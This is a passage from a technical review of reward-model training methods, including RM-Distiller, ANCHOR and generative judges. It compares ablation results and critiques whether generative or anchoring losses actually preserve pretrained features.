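RM-Distiller, like the experiment with image reward models, takes the text for its generative loss from a larger teacher model. But the teacher also chooses the preferred answers, scores them and writes new ones, so the generative loss is only one of the ways the student learns from the teacher. Most of the published results are for the complete method, but Zhou and colleagues report one series of experiments that adds the parts of the method one at a time, with the generative loss last.

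### The student and its training pairs

The student is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the teacher is either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode turned off. For the main experiments, Zhou and colleagues took 10,000 instructions from Skywork-Preference, a public preference dataset, but not its answers or labels. Four other language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, answered the instructions. For each instruction, the teacher scored two randomly selected answers from 1 to 10, and the higher-scoring one was labeled as chosen.

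Pairs like these often differ in length and formatting as well as quality, so the teacher also makes pairs that differ as little as possible. It writes its own answer to the instruction, explains why the rejected answer is worse, and fixes the rejected answer with the smallest edit it can. In one example, the instruction is to explain how to get the last element of a list in Python. The rejected answer uses `L[0]`, which returns the first element, and the edited answer changes only that to `L[-1]`. The edited answer becomes the chosen answer in a new pair, and a student can't tell the two apart by length or style.

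The student is trained to match the difference between the teacher's scores for the two answers in a pair. This was difficult for the edited pairs because the teacher often gave their nearly identical answers the same score. Zhou and colleagues therefore prompt the teacher with its earlier score for the rejected answer and its explanation of the fault, and have it score the edited answer on the same scale. They keep the new pair only if the edited answer scores more than 3 points higher.

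The student trains on the original and new pairs together for one epoch, in batches of 16. The generative loss is computed on the same teacher answers that guided the edits.

### Adding one part at a time

The table gives accuracy in percent, with each row adding one part to those above it. In RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, the good answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard comparisons, the bad answer does.

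| Teacher | Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Bradley-Terry | 70.3 | 55.9 | 91.9 | 62.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o | Score regression | 72.7 | 57.3 | 90.9 | 61.9 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | + edited pairs | 76.8 | 58.8 | 79.8 | 61.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | + generative loss | 79.5 | 61.1 | 86.4 | 64.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Bradley-Terry | 71.8 | 56.7 | 89.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |
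| Qwen3-14B | Score regression | 75.7 | 59.5 | 89.6 | 63.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | + edited pairs | 78.7 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 65.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | + generative loss | 80.2 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 66.3 | 34.6 |

With GPT-4o as the teacher, the generative loss added 2.7 points on RewardBench and 2.3 on RM-Bench. With Qwen3-14B, it added 1.5 and 1.2. The other two parts together added more in every case, including 6.5 points on RewardBench with GPT-4o and 6.9 with Qwen3-14B.

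The two teachers improved different abilities. With GPT-4o as the teacher, accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions rose from 43.6%, which is below chance, to 51.1%, which is about chance. Safety rose by 4 points and reasoning fell by 1.7. With Qwen3-14B, the harder chat questions improved by only 0.2 points and reasoning improved by 3.6. The student had the same pretrained weights both times, so if the generative loss mainly protected what those weights encoded, one might expect the same abilities to benefit. The pattern isn't conclusive, because each teacher also labelled and edited its own set of pairs.

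On RM-Bench, the two teachers had opposite effects on the student's reliance on style. GPT-4o's text raised Easy accuracy by 6.6 points and lowered Hard accuracy by 2.4, while Qwen3-14B's text lowered Easy accuracy by 1.6 and raised Hard accuracy by 4.3. Most of GPT-4o's average gain therefore came from Easy comparisons, where the more elaborate answer is the correct one. Normal accuracy, which style affects less directly, improved by 3.0 points with GPT-4o and 0.9 with Qwen3-14B.

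Zhou and colleagues also prompted the original student, before any reward training, to judge the same answers. It got 49.4% on Normal comparisons, no better than guessing, and 34.3% on Hard ones. Bradley-Terry training on GPT-4o's labels raised Normal accuracy to 62.3% but cut Hard accuracy to 13.6%. The comparison is rough because prompting and a reward head measure the model's judgement in different ways. Still, a model that gets better at judging substance while becoming much more biased towards style has probably learned a shortcut, and the results don't require that it lost information. Training on the edited pairs, which rule out this shortcut, brought Hard accuracy back to 34.6% without the generative loss.

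### How much text, and which loss

Zhou and colleagues varied the weight of the log-likelihood term with GPT-4o as the teacher. They then fixed that weight at 0.2, the best value, and varied the weight of the KL term with Qwen3-14B.

| Teacher | Log-likelihood | KL | Preference loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 60.5 | 37.7 |
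| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 79.5 | 61.1 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 78.7 | 61.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 78.9 | 60.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 78.2 | 62.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 80.2 | 62.7 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 79.0 | 61.6 | 31.5 |

With GPT-4o as the teacher, the gain in RewardBench accuracy grows as the weight rises to 0.2, but at 0.3 accuracy is slightly lower than with no text. Reasoning accuracy falls the most, from 89.1% to 84.6%. Accuracy on the harder chat questions is still higher than without the text, at 46.5%, but larger losses in other categories outweigh this gain.

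With Qwen3-14B as the teacher, the log-likelihood term alone barely changed the RewardBench score and lowered the RM-Bench score by 1.1 points. The student improved on both benchmarks only when training also included the KL term, and the RewardBench gain was clear at only one of the three KL weights. So training on a teacher's text is not sufficient, even at the log-likelihood weight that worked best with the other teacher.

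These rows also help explain the opposite results on Hard comparisons. At a weight of 0.2, the log-likelihood term lowered Hard accuracy with both teachers, by 2.4 points with GPT-4o and 2.8 with Qwen3-14B. Adding the KL term with Qwen3-14B then raised it from 27.5% to 34.6%. GPT-4o's probabilities weren't available, so its student trained without the KL term, which seems to have reduced the reliance on style. At a weight of 0.1, however, GPT-4o's text raised Hard accuracy by 3.1 points, and the setting with the best average isn't the one with the least style bias.

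The benefit of the KL term could come from preserving the student's pretrained backbone. Qwen3-14B is from the same family as the student, so matching its probabilities may keep the student's probabilities close to their original values. The benefit could also come from the student learning from a better model.

### How large the gains are compared with chance

Zhou and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without repeated seeds or error bars. A rough estimate of the variation between seeds comes from Xie and colleagues, who trained reward models of similar size on 40,000 pairs. Over five seeds, the standard error of their average gain on RewardBench was 0.6 points. Multiplying by the square root of five gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for the gain from a single seed. On this estimate, the gain of 2.7 points with GPT-4o is about two standard deviations, and the gain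 of 1.5 points with Qwen3-14B is little more than one. The estimate is rough because the models and the data differ.

The choice of weights adds to the problem, because Zhou and colleagues chose 0.2 for both terms using results on RewardBench and RM-Bench, the same tests they use to measure the gain. If the weight had no effect and results varied as above, the best of three runs with a generative loss would still beat a single run without one by about 0.8 points on average.

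The improvement in the GPT-4o sweep is harder to attribute to chance, because weights of 0.1 and 0.2 both improved results on both benchmarks. The Qwen3-14B sweep is less regular. On RewardBench, its three KL weights changed accuracy by −0.5, +1.5 and +0.3 points relative to training without any text.

In another ablation with Qwen3-14B, scoring the edited pairs with the earlier score and explanation in view, instead of scoring both answers afresh, raised RewardBench accuracy from 75.8% to 78.7%. This change to the labels improved accuracy almost twice as much as the generative loss did. A further ablation with the same model varied how far the teacher's score had to rise for an edited pair to stay in the data. Thresholds between 1 and 4 points gave RewardBench accuracies between 79.0% and 80.2%, a range nearly as large as the gain from the generative loss, although the threshold is unrelated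 to protecting the backbone.

### What else changes with the generative loss

Even if the gains are real, several things change along with the generative loss that could produce them without preserving anything.

The teacher's answers are new training data, and they answer the same questions that the student has to judge. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. The rejected answer says that 9.11 is bigger, and the edited answer replaces "bigger" with "smaller". The generative loss trains the student to write the teacher's worked solution. If the student could not reliably compare decimals, this could teach it how, and the reward head could then use that knowledge. With 10,000 instructions, the student receives a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers.

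GRM's experiment with web pages, papers and books avoided much of this problem, because such text doesn't answer the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues report no equivalent control. One especially informative control would be the one described earlier, which uses a frozen copy of the original student as the teacher. Another would train the student on the teacher's answers, then train it to score with no generative loss. If that student did as well as one trained to score with the generative loss, the benefit would come from what it learned from the teacher, because nothing would protect the backbone during reward training.

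Raising the weight on the text loss also reduces the influence of the preference loss. The optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradients, so scaling down the preference loss alone would barely slow training. But the two losses share each step in the backbone, so as the text loss's gradient grows, preferences determine less of the step, much as if they had a lower learning rate. A lower learning rate disturbs the pretrained features less and needs no extra computation, so it is an important comparison. Zhou and colleagues list only one learning rate, 0.00001, for their student reward models.

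The ablation adds the generative loss only to a model that already uses score regression and edited pairs, never to one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The results therefore don't directly test whether it repairs damage from the standard pairwise loss. It might help more there, because the plain baseline has more faults to correct, or it might work only with the other two parts. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues concerns squared error with a random head, which is closer to score regression than to Bradley-Terry training, so feature distortion is plausible in this experiment. Training the head first would test for it, but the experiment doesn't include that comparison.

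Zhou and colleagues also don't measure hidden states. They don't compare the student's effective rank before and after training or fit probes, and they don't check whether the student can still write fluent text. Their evidence that the generative loss "prevents representation collapse" is the improvement in accuracy, which any of the alternatives above could also explain.

### The complete method on other tests

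The remaining experiments compare the complete RM-Distiller method with other methods, most often the plain Bradley-Terry baseline. They show how useful the method is as a whole, but not whether the generative loss contributes.

| Test | Teacher | Student before reward training, prompted | Bradley-Terry | RM-Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalBiasBench | GPT-4o | 44.4 | 30.0 | 57.5 |
| EvalBiasBench | Qwen3-14B | 44.4 | 47.5 | 63.8 |
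| IFBench | GPT-4o | 36.9 | 50.2 | 57.9 |
| IFBench | Qwen3-14B | 36.9 | 52.5 | 57.7 |

EvalBiasBench contains answers designed to exploit known biases of automatic judges, such as a preference for length. The baseline did worse than the prompted student when trained on GPT-4o's labels, but slightly better when trained on Qwen3-14B's. The student and the loss were the same in both cases, so the baseline's low score with GPT-4o probably comes more from the labelled pairs than from the pairwise loss. The test also appears to have only 80 items, judging by the percentages in its six categories, which gives a standard error of more than 5 points.

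RM-Distiller remained heavily biased towards length. In that category it was right on 17.7% of items with GPT-4o (baseline 5.9%) and 29.4% with Qwen3-14B (baseline 11.8%). With Qwen3-14B it also did worse than the baseline in two categories. One was familiar knowledge, where a method that safeguards general knowledge might be expected to do well. Accuracy there fell from 75% to 50%, a drop of three items out of about twelve.

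IFBench tests whether a reward model recognises answers that obey the constraints in an instruction. RM-Distiller scored higher than both its teachers, GPT-4o (50.8%) and Qwen3-14B (54.2%), which were prompted to judge. The student can't have gained this advantage simply by copying the teachers' verdicts. Training on pairs where a small edit fixes a fault could plausibly explain it, but there is no ablation on IFBench.

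With only 1,000 instructions, the baseline scored 50.3% on RewardBench with GPT-4o's labels and 64.6% with Qwen3-14B's. RM-Distiller scored 76.1% and 76.4%, higher than the baseline scored with all 10,000. The baseline's results look more like a failure to learn than a loss of earlier knowledge, since the head starts from random values and one pass over 1,000 pairs in batches of 16 is only 63 steps. RM-Distiller gets more from each instruction because it adds an edited pair, a numerical target and the teacher's answer.

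Zhou and colleagues also trained a student on 10,000 instructions from an Arabic preference dataset, with Qwen3-14B as the teacher. On 1,000 test examples from the same dataset, RM-Distiller scored 85.4%, compared with 72.2% for the baseline. Five general reward models, all built on larger networks, scored between 75.9% and 83.2%. Because the training and test examples come from one source, this result shows adaptation to a new domain but not how well the student handles unfamiliar data.

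In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the Skywork dataset's answers and labels but used only the pairs on which the teacher agreed with the label. RM-Distiller scored 83.6% and 84.5% on RewardBench with the two teachers, compared with 73.8% for the plain baseline. Its advantage on RM-Bench was smaller (65.9% and 66.4% against 63.2%), and it did worse than the baseline on Hard comparisons (42.0% and 40.5% against 43.2%). A simpler method, which uses the teacher's scores to require a larger reward gap for some pairs of answers than for others, reached 48.2% and 49.1% on Hard comparisons without a generative loss, and its RM-Bench average was within a point of RM-Distiller's. RM-Distiller loses much of its advantage in judging substance over style when the preference labels are better.

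### Reinforcement learning with the distilled models

Zhou and colleagues then used the reward models, all of which had GPT-4o as their teacher, to train a policy. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on conversations, then trained it on two sets of prompts with PPO or a related algorithm (GRPO or DAPO). In AlpacaEval 2.0, a language model compares the policy's answers with reference answers, and the resulting win rate can be adjusted for length.

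| Prompts | Algorithm | Bradley-Terry | RM-Distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | PPO | 14.32 | 16.90 |
| HH-RLHF | GRPO | 17.89 | 20.10 |
| HH-RLHF | DAPO | 18.25 | 20.52 |
| ShareGPT | PPO | 13.80 | 16.24 |
| ShareGPT | GRPO | 17.92 | 19.85 |
| ShareGPT | DAPO | 17.45 | 20.15 |

The length-adjusted win rate was 8.86% before reinforcement learning. Both reward models improved it substantially, and RM-Distiller's improvement was 1.9 to 2.7 points larger. The difference between these two reward models is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was consistent across six comparisons. However, the policies appear to share the same pair of reward models, so the comparisons don't show how much the difference would change if the student were trained again with another seed.

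GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, which favours both reward models but possibly RM-Distiller more, because it learned from GPT-4o's scores, edits and writing as well as its choices. In a customer service test for an online shop, five expert annotators, rather than GPT-4o, rated answers to 1,000 internal test questions from 1 to 5. The policy averaged 3.1 before reinforcement learning, 3.4 with the baseline reward model and 3.5 with RM-Distiller. RM-Distiller's advantage over the baseline is 0.1 points, which Zhou and colleagues call a large margin.

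These experiments don't measure overoptimization. The training curves show smoother gradients with RM-Distiller and rising rewards under both reward models, but none tracks a more trusted measure of quality during training. GRM's experiments with a gold model are more informative about overoptimization.

### Other scorers that learn from generated text

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes LatentRM, which pairs a scalar reward model with a generator that writes critiques. Earlier methods attached a teacher's critiques to the answer before scoring it, or trained the reward model to write such critiques itself. LatentRM instead trains the generator to write critiques that make the reward model's preference predictions more accurate, and both parts learn from the generator's latest critiques. The paper reports that LatentRM outperforms scalar,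 generative and hybrid reward models on familiar and unfamiliar data. But because the reward model uses the critiques when scoring, the improvement could come from the additional reasoning, so it doesn't show that the backbone kept its pretrained features.

*Z-Reward* (2026) transfers a teacher's reasoning to a student model that scores images. The student produces an output during training, and each token becomes more probable if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less probable otherwise. The score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the student gives each one. An image halfway between 3 and 4 can therefore receive 3.5, whereas the written score would be a whole number. The language-model head produces the reward, without a separate reward head, so training on text improves the score directly as well as through the backbone.

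*Joint Reward Modeling* is closer to RM-Distiller because it keeps a separate reward head, but Yang, Long and colleagues found a very different best weight for the text. Accuracy on EditReward-Bench rose from 79.2% with no text to 83.2% at a weight of 0.3 and 85.1% at 0.7, then fell to 84.7% at 0.9. On the second benchmark, MMRB2, accuracy was still rising at 0.9, where it reached 70.9%. RM-Distiller had lost its whole gain from GPT-4o's text at a weight of 0.3. The kind of text may explain the difference. Explanations of an edited image's faults train the backbone to detect features that are useful to the reward head, while a teacher's answer to a prompt contains no assessment of the two answers being compared.

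The result also held with a second, older base model, which reached 83.7% on EditReward-Bench. An earlier reward model built on the same base had scored 79.2%, as reported by its own developers. Yang, Long and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with three seeds and found gains of 0.95 and 0.48 on the two image-editing benchmarks, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04. They also had the trained language-model head criticise flawed images, and image editors used its criticism to produce better versions. So this backbone could still support useful text after reward training, which RM-Distiller's experiments did not test.

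Their measurements of hidden states include the model trained on plain captions, which helps separate the effect of text in general from that of expert criticism. The published effective rank is 46.86 with ranking alone, 78.67 with captions and 91.77 with explanations. By these figures, captions account for 71% of the increase in rank but only about half of the gain in accuracy. However, the rank for captions may be wrong. Effective rank is the exponential of spectral entropy, which the same table lists. The two agree for the other models, but the entropy for captions, 4.1023, corresponds to an effective rank of 60.5. Captions would then account for only 30% of the increase.

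Yang, Long and colleagues don't report the effective rank of the model trained on shuffled explanations, which would be the most useful figure here because that model was far less accurate than the one trained on ranking alone. A high effective rank would mean that training on text can keep many dimensions in use while making the reward model worse. A low one would strengthen the evidence linking the number of dimensions in use to accuracy.

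## Other ways to protect the backbone

A generative loss limits damage to the backbone indirectly, by training it to keep predicting text. Hidden-state anchoring directly penalises the distance between the reward model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the network it started from. It needs no text except the answers the model already scores. If it protects the backbone as well as a generative loss does, an anchor doesn't have to be generative.

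Researchers proposed such a penalty for ordinary fine-tuning in 2022. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao et al., 2026) adapted it to reward models in a method called ANCHOR.

### A penalty on moving the hidden states

ANCHOR passes each answer through both the reward model and the frozen copy. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the hidden states have $d$ dimensions, the penalty is the average squared change per coordinate at the last layer:

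$$D = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|h_t - h_t^{\text{frozen}}\big\|^2$$

The total loss adds this penalty for both answers in a pair, $a$ and $b$, to the preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,(D_a + D_b)$$

Unlike a text loss, the penalty applies to the worse answer as well as the better one, and it acts on the last token's hidden state. But that state is only one term in an average over the answer's tokens. In a 200-token answer, moving it by 2 in every coordinate adds only 0.02 to $D$, so training can still change it a great deal.

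ANCHOR's penalty also applies equally to changes in every direction, including harmless ones such as flipping a coordinate's sign, whereas a text loss strongly penalizes changes that spoil its predictions and hardly penalizes others. Because the frozen copy is the student's own starting point, ANCHOR can't teach the student anything new. A gain from ANCHOR is therefore better evidence than a gain from a teacher's text that preserving the backbone helps.

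### The weak-to-strong test

Le and colleagues tested ANCHOR in the weak-to-strong setting of Burns and colleagues, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. They split each training set in half, trained a small model on the true labels in one half, and used it to label the other half for a larger student. The model pairs were Llama 1B and 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B and 8B.

The weak teacher gives a probability $q$ that answer $a$ is better, and the student's own probability is $p$. The preference loss is

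$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

With a linear head, this pushes the hidden state of $a$ by $(q-p)w$. If the teacher is 70% confident, the push falls to zero at a score gap of 0.85. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the push never reaches zero, so this setting puts less pressure on the hidden states to keep moving.

Each student trained on one dataset, then judged pairs from two others without further training. Three datasets concern helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Le and colleagues measure the student's gain in accuracy over its weak teacher on each test. They also report a net score, which subtracts any fall below the teacher on the training dataset. A student trained on HelpSteer3 with one method beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but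 fell 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3, for a net score of −5.72.

The table gives gains over the weak teacher, in percentage points, for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3. The last row is calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, weak labels | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Lower-rank LoRA (8 instead of 16) | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
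| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Weight interpolation | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| L2-SP | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Confidence loss | −2.12 | 8.06 | 7.64 |
| ANCHOR | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |
| Plain, true labels | 5.31 | 8.02 | 9.61 |

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out pairs from the training dataset. Weight interpolation trains as usual, then shrinks the change in the weights, in this case to 75% of its original size. L2-SP penalises the squared distance between the current weights and the pretrained ones. On unfamiliar pairs, all of these did better than plain training, so changing the network less helps here.

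ANCHOR did better than these on Anthropic Helpful, but L2-SP did better on UltraFeedback. The comparison also depends on the penalty's strength. A weaker L2-SP penalty gained 6.16 points on Anthropic Helpful and 7.58 on UltraFeedback, for an average of 6.9, compared with 8.1 for ANCHOR. ANCHOR's average may be higher because distance in weights is only a rough guide to changes in hidden states. A small change to one weight can affect them more than a large change to another.

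When interpolation went further and kept only half of the weight change, the student fell 17 points below its teacher on HelpSteer3, to about 57%. The head had probably learned to use features that existed only after the backbone had changed.

### Is the gain due to preservation?

The confidence loss encourages the student to trust its own confident predictions over the weak labels. Although it doesn't constrain the hidden states, it came within 0.13 points of ANCHOR on Anthropic Helpful, but it lost accuracy on HelpSteer3. Plain training on true labels also came close to ANCHOR on Anthropic Helpful, and it did better than ANCHOR on the other two tests. Much of the damage that ANCHOR prevents in this case therefore seems to come from learning the weak teacher's mistakes.

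The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 is also a favourable case. Across all 24 transfers between datasets, ANCHOR was more accurate than plain weak-label training in 17, and its average advantage was 0.9 points. Without the Llama student's transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the average falls to 0.7. On the datasets the students trained on, the average advantage was 1.1 points. Feature distortion should mainly harm performance on unfamiliar data, so the larger gain on familiar data suggests that ANCHOR also works as an ordinary regulariser against noisy labels.

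ANCHOR removes most of the harm from weak labels but leaves the larger gap between datasets. A strong model trained on one dataset's true labels is on average 5.2 points less accurate on a second dataset than a model trained on the second dataset's true labels. Weak labels add 1.15 points to this shortfall with plain training and 0.23 with ANCHOR. Le and colleagues didn't add the anchor to training on true labels, which would show whether it can also reduce the gap between datasets.

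The hidden states were tested by freezing the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitting a linear probe to each, using true HelpSteer3 labels. On Anthropic Helpful, the probe was right on 55.1% of pairs with plain training, 59.0% with the confidence loss and 60.0% with ANCHOR. Since every probe was fitted to the same true labels, the difference must lie in the hidden states and not just in the reward head. This is more direct evidence about the hidden states than the students' accuracy alone. But there is no probe result for the frozen copy, so the comparison doesn't show whether plain training destroyed useful information or ANCHOR helped the student develop more of it. The confidence loss also produced most of the improvement without an anchor.

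Le and colleagues got larger gains with a weaker anchor to the pretrained network. When they lowered $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.001 to 0.0001, the gain on Anthropic Helpful rose from 5.25 to 7.10 to 8.19, and the other tests followed the same trend. The hidden states stayed closest to the originals at 0.01, where the students were least accurate.

The best weight is surprisingly small. If every coordinate in both answers changed by 1, the penalty would add only 0.0002 to the loss, while the preference loss is 0.693 for a student that scores both answers equally. The penalty could still matter because most directions in the hidden state don't affect the score. Keeping those directions fixed barely raises the preference loss, so even a weak penalty can favour the solution that changes them least. Le and colleagues tested no positive value below 0.0001, so the best weight may be smaller still.

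In one of the 24 transfers, a student trained with ANCHOR did worse than its weak teacher. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.61 points below the teacher on Anthropic Helpful, while plain training almost matched the teacher. Changing the anchor's strength or layer didn't fix this. Training on true labels also left the student below the weak teacher, which suggests a mismatch between the datasets. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the datasets also differ in prompts and annotation rules. Le and colleagues say their experiments can't separate these causes or show that movement of the hidden states is the only one.

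In a representative run, ANCHOR increased training time by 14% because of the extra pass through the frozen copy, but it used no more memory. With LoRA, the frozen copy can be the same network with LoRA's corrections switched off, so it doesn't need extra space. ANCHOR adds no computation to scoring. In a best-of-4 test on UltraFeedback, it picked the top answer 2.2 percentage points more often than plain training, averaged over three training datasets. Le and colleagues didn't train a policy with the resulting reward models.

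### Attention maps and frozen layers

An extra loss on the backbone can also help without keeping it near its starting point. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) trains a reward model to imitate the attention patterns (how much each token draws on the others) of a much smaller network from the BERT family. Unlike a reward model, the small network processes both answers together and lets each token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

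GPT-4o then compared policies trained with the resulting reward model against policies trained with an ordinary one. Per 100 comparisons, the new policy won 37 and lost 24 on helpfulness, and won 49 and lost 30 on summaries. The teacher supplies no text, and the method adds about 5% to the time per training batch. Zang attributes the ordinary model's faults partly to one-way attention, saying it stops the model from interacting with earlier tokens. That explanation is doubtful, because one-way attention blocks only later tokens, so the last token can attend to everything before it.

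Another approach is to freeze the backbone after the initial reward training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep updating a reward model while a policy trains against it, but change only the scoring head and a small module that takes the policy's hidden states as input. They freeze the rest to preserve its general representations. The method raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 5% to 8%, but it also gives the reward model a new source of information, so the result doesn't show that freezing helped. Freezing at this stage also can't undo damage from the initial training.

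### More and better preference data

If pairwise training steadily destroyed useful features, reward models trained on very large preference datasets should generalise badly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The table compares their 8B Llama model with an earlier model of the same size and base family, trained on 80,000 pairs. JudgeBench contains pairs of correct and incorrect answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

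| Training pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RM-Bench Hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 49.3 | 62.9 |
| 26 million | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

Without a generative loss or any other anchor, accuracy rose by 37 points on Hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The smaller model, at 3B parameters, reached 67.8%. RM-Distiller's student reached 34.6%. It is also a 3B model, but it comes from another family and was trained on 10,000 instructions.

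The quality of the labels mattered more than their number. Annotators checked some of the pairs using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more by following those examples. A reward model then helped choose which of the remaining pairs to keep or relabel. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the initial small set, while adding curated pairs kept improving the model. Reversing the labels on discarded pairs and putting them back improved it further.

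These results are evidence that pairwise training at scale doesn't inevitably cause collapse, but they don't show that the hidden states kept everything. Data from more than 40 sources gives the model more distinctions to learn, so more features affect the score and fewer can be discarded. It also makes the benchmarks more similar to the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues infer from accuracy that their models have less biased representations, much as Zhou and colleagues infer from accuracy that theirs haven't collapsed. There is no anchored model trained on the same 26 million pairs for comparison.

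The final training runs also took only about 2,500 steps, so weight decay had little time to take effect. Puri and Prakash measured hidden states in two models, apparently from this series, that had trained on 26 million pairs. In the Llama reward model, the hidden states of sound and harmful answers were 27.6° apart before further training, compared with 19° in the underlying language model. If the two measurements are comparable, large-scale reward training had widened this distinction, though it may have narrowed others.

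A much smaller dataset gives clearer evidence about shortcuts. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons from specialist annotators. They trained reward models from Llama 3.3 70B with a Bradley-Terry loss that gives more weight to stronger preferences. Their highest RM-Bench score, 82.4%, came from a model trained only on the multilingual part of the data. Models trained on three older datasets, with the same starting model and loss, scored 73.6% to 77.3%.

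The model's style bias depended heavily on which part of HelpSteer3 it was trained on. Hard accuracy was 80.0% after training on the multilingual part and 52.2% after training on the coding part. The coding annotators had instructions to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and the model trained on their preferences had the highest Easy score, 94.0%. That model learned from its preference data to favor presentation more. A general tendency of the pairwise loss to damage the backbone wouldn't explain a 28-point difference between two models trained with the same loss.

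### Models that write before they score

A reward model can also keep its ability to generate text by using that ability when it scores answers. In CLoud, which Ankner and colleagues proposed in 2024, the model writes a critique of an answer and then gives a numerical reward. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these critiques serve mainly to improve the reward, rather than to explain how to fix the answer.

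Other models have no separate reward head. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes GenRM, which scores an answer by predicting a token, and judge models that write a critique before giving a score or naming the better answer. *GRAM* also outputs its preference through the language-model head. This design avoids the randomly initialized reward head that causes distortion in Kumar and colleagues' theorem. But training a model to give verdicts still changes its backbone, and nothing in the design preserves its other abilities.

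CLoud scored below the plain Bradley-Terry baseline on RewardBench when Zhou and colleagues compared it with RM-Distiller. It scored 64.2% against 70.3% with GPT-4o as the teacher, and 68.1% against 71.8% with Qwen3-14B. Most of the loss was in reasoning, where CLoud scored 63.6% against the baseline's 81.0% with GPT-4o, and 67.5% against 83.5% with Qwen3-14B. This was a competitor's version of CLoud, built on a 3B student and trained on 10,000 instructions, so it may not reflect what the original can do. Still, the results show that learning to generate critiques doesn't guarantee a better reward model.

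The quality of the critiques probably explains part of this. The same experiments included SynRM, which gives the reward model the teacher's critiques in both training and scoring. SynRM scored 75.4% and 78.0% with the two teachers, well above the baseline. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), the original SynRM paper, also found that scores depend on the critic. A reward model built on LLaMA 7B scored 54.5% on RewardBench's reasoning questions without critiques, 75.0% with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo and 43.1% with critiques from a 7B chat model. Poor critiques may likewise lower the accuracy of a 3B student that writes its own.

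Wang and colleagues compared scalar models with generative judges trained on the same preferences. They used reinforcement learning to train the judges to write critiques and then score the answers. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
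| English parts | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |

The best generative scores were 1.8 points higher than the best scalar ones on RM-Bench and 1.4 points higher on JudgeBench. Averaging 32 judgements raised the best scores to 85.5% and 78.6%. But a single judgement takes more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar score, which Wang and colleagues consider impractical for much reinforcement learning.

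The starting models also differed. The scalar models began from Llama 3.3 70B and the judges from a 49B reasoning model derived from the same family, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the language-model head. Wang and colleagues had first tried and failed to build the judge from Llama 3.3 70B, which suggests that the generative approach depends on a model that already reasons well.

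With all of HelpSteer3 as training data, the judge's advantage on RM-Bench came entirely from mathematics (8.7 points) and coding (8.9 points). Chat was almost unchanged, safety was slightly worse, and Hard accuracy fell from 71.9% to 71.2%. Working through a problem before judging it would produce this pattern even if the scalar model's backbone were undamaged. The JudgeBench gains are harder to explain this way, because the largest, 8.4 points, was in knowledge.

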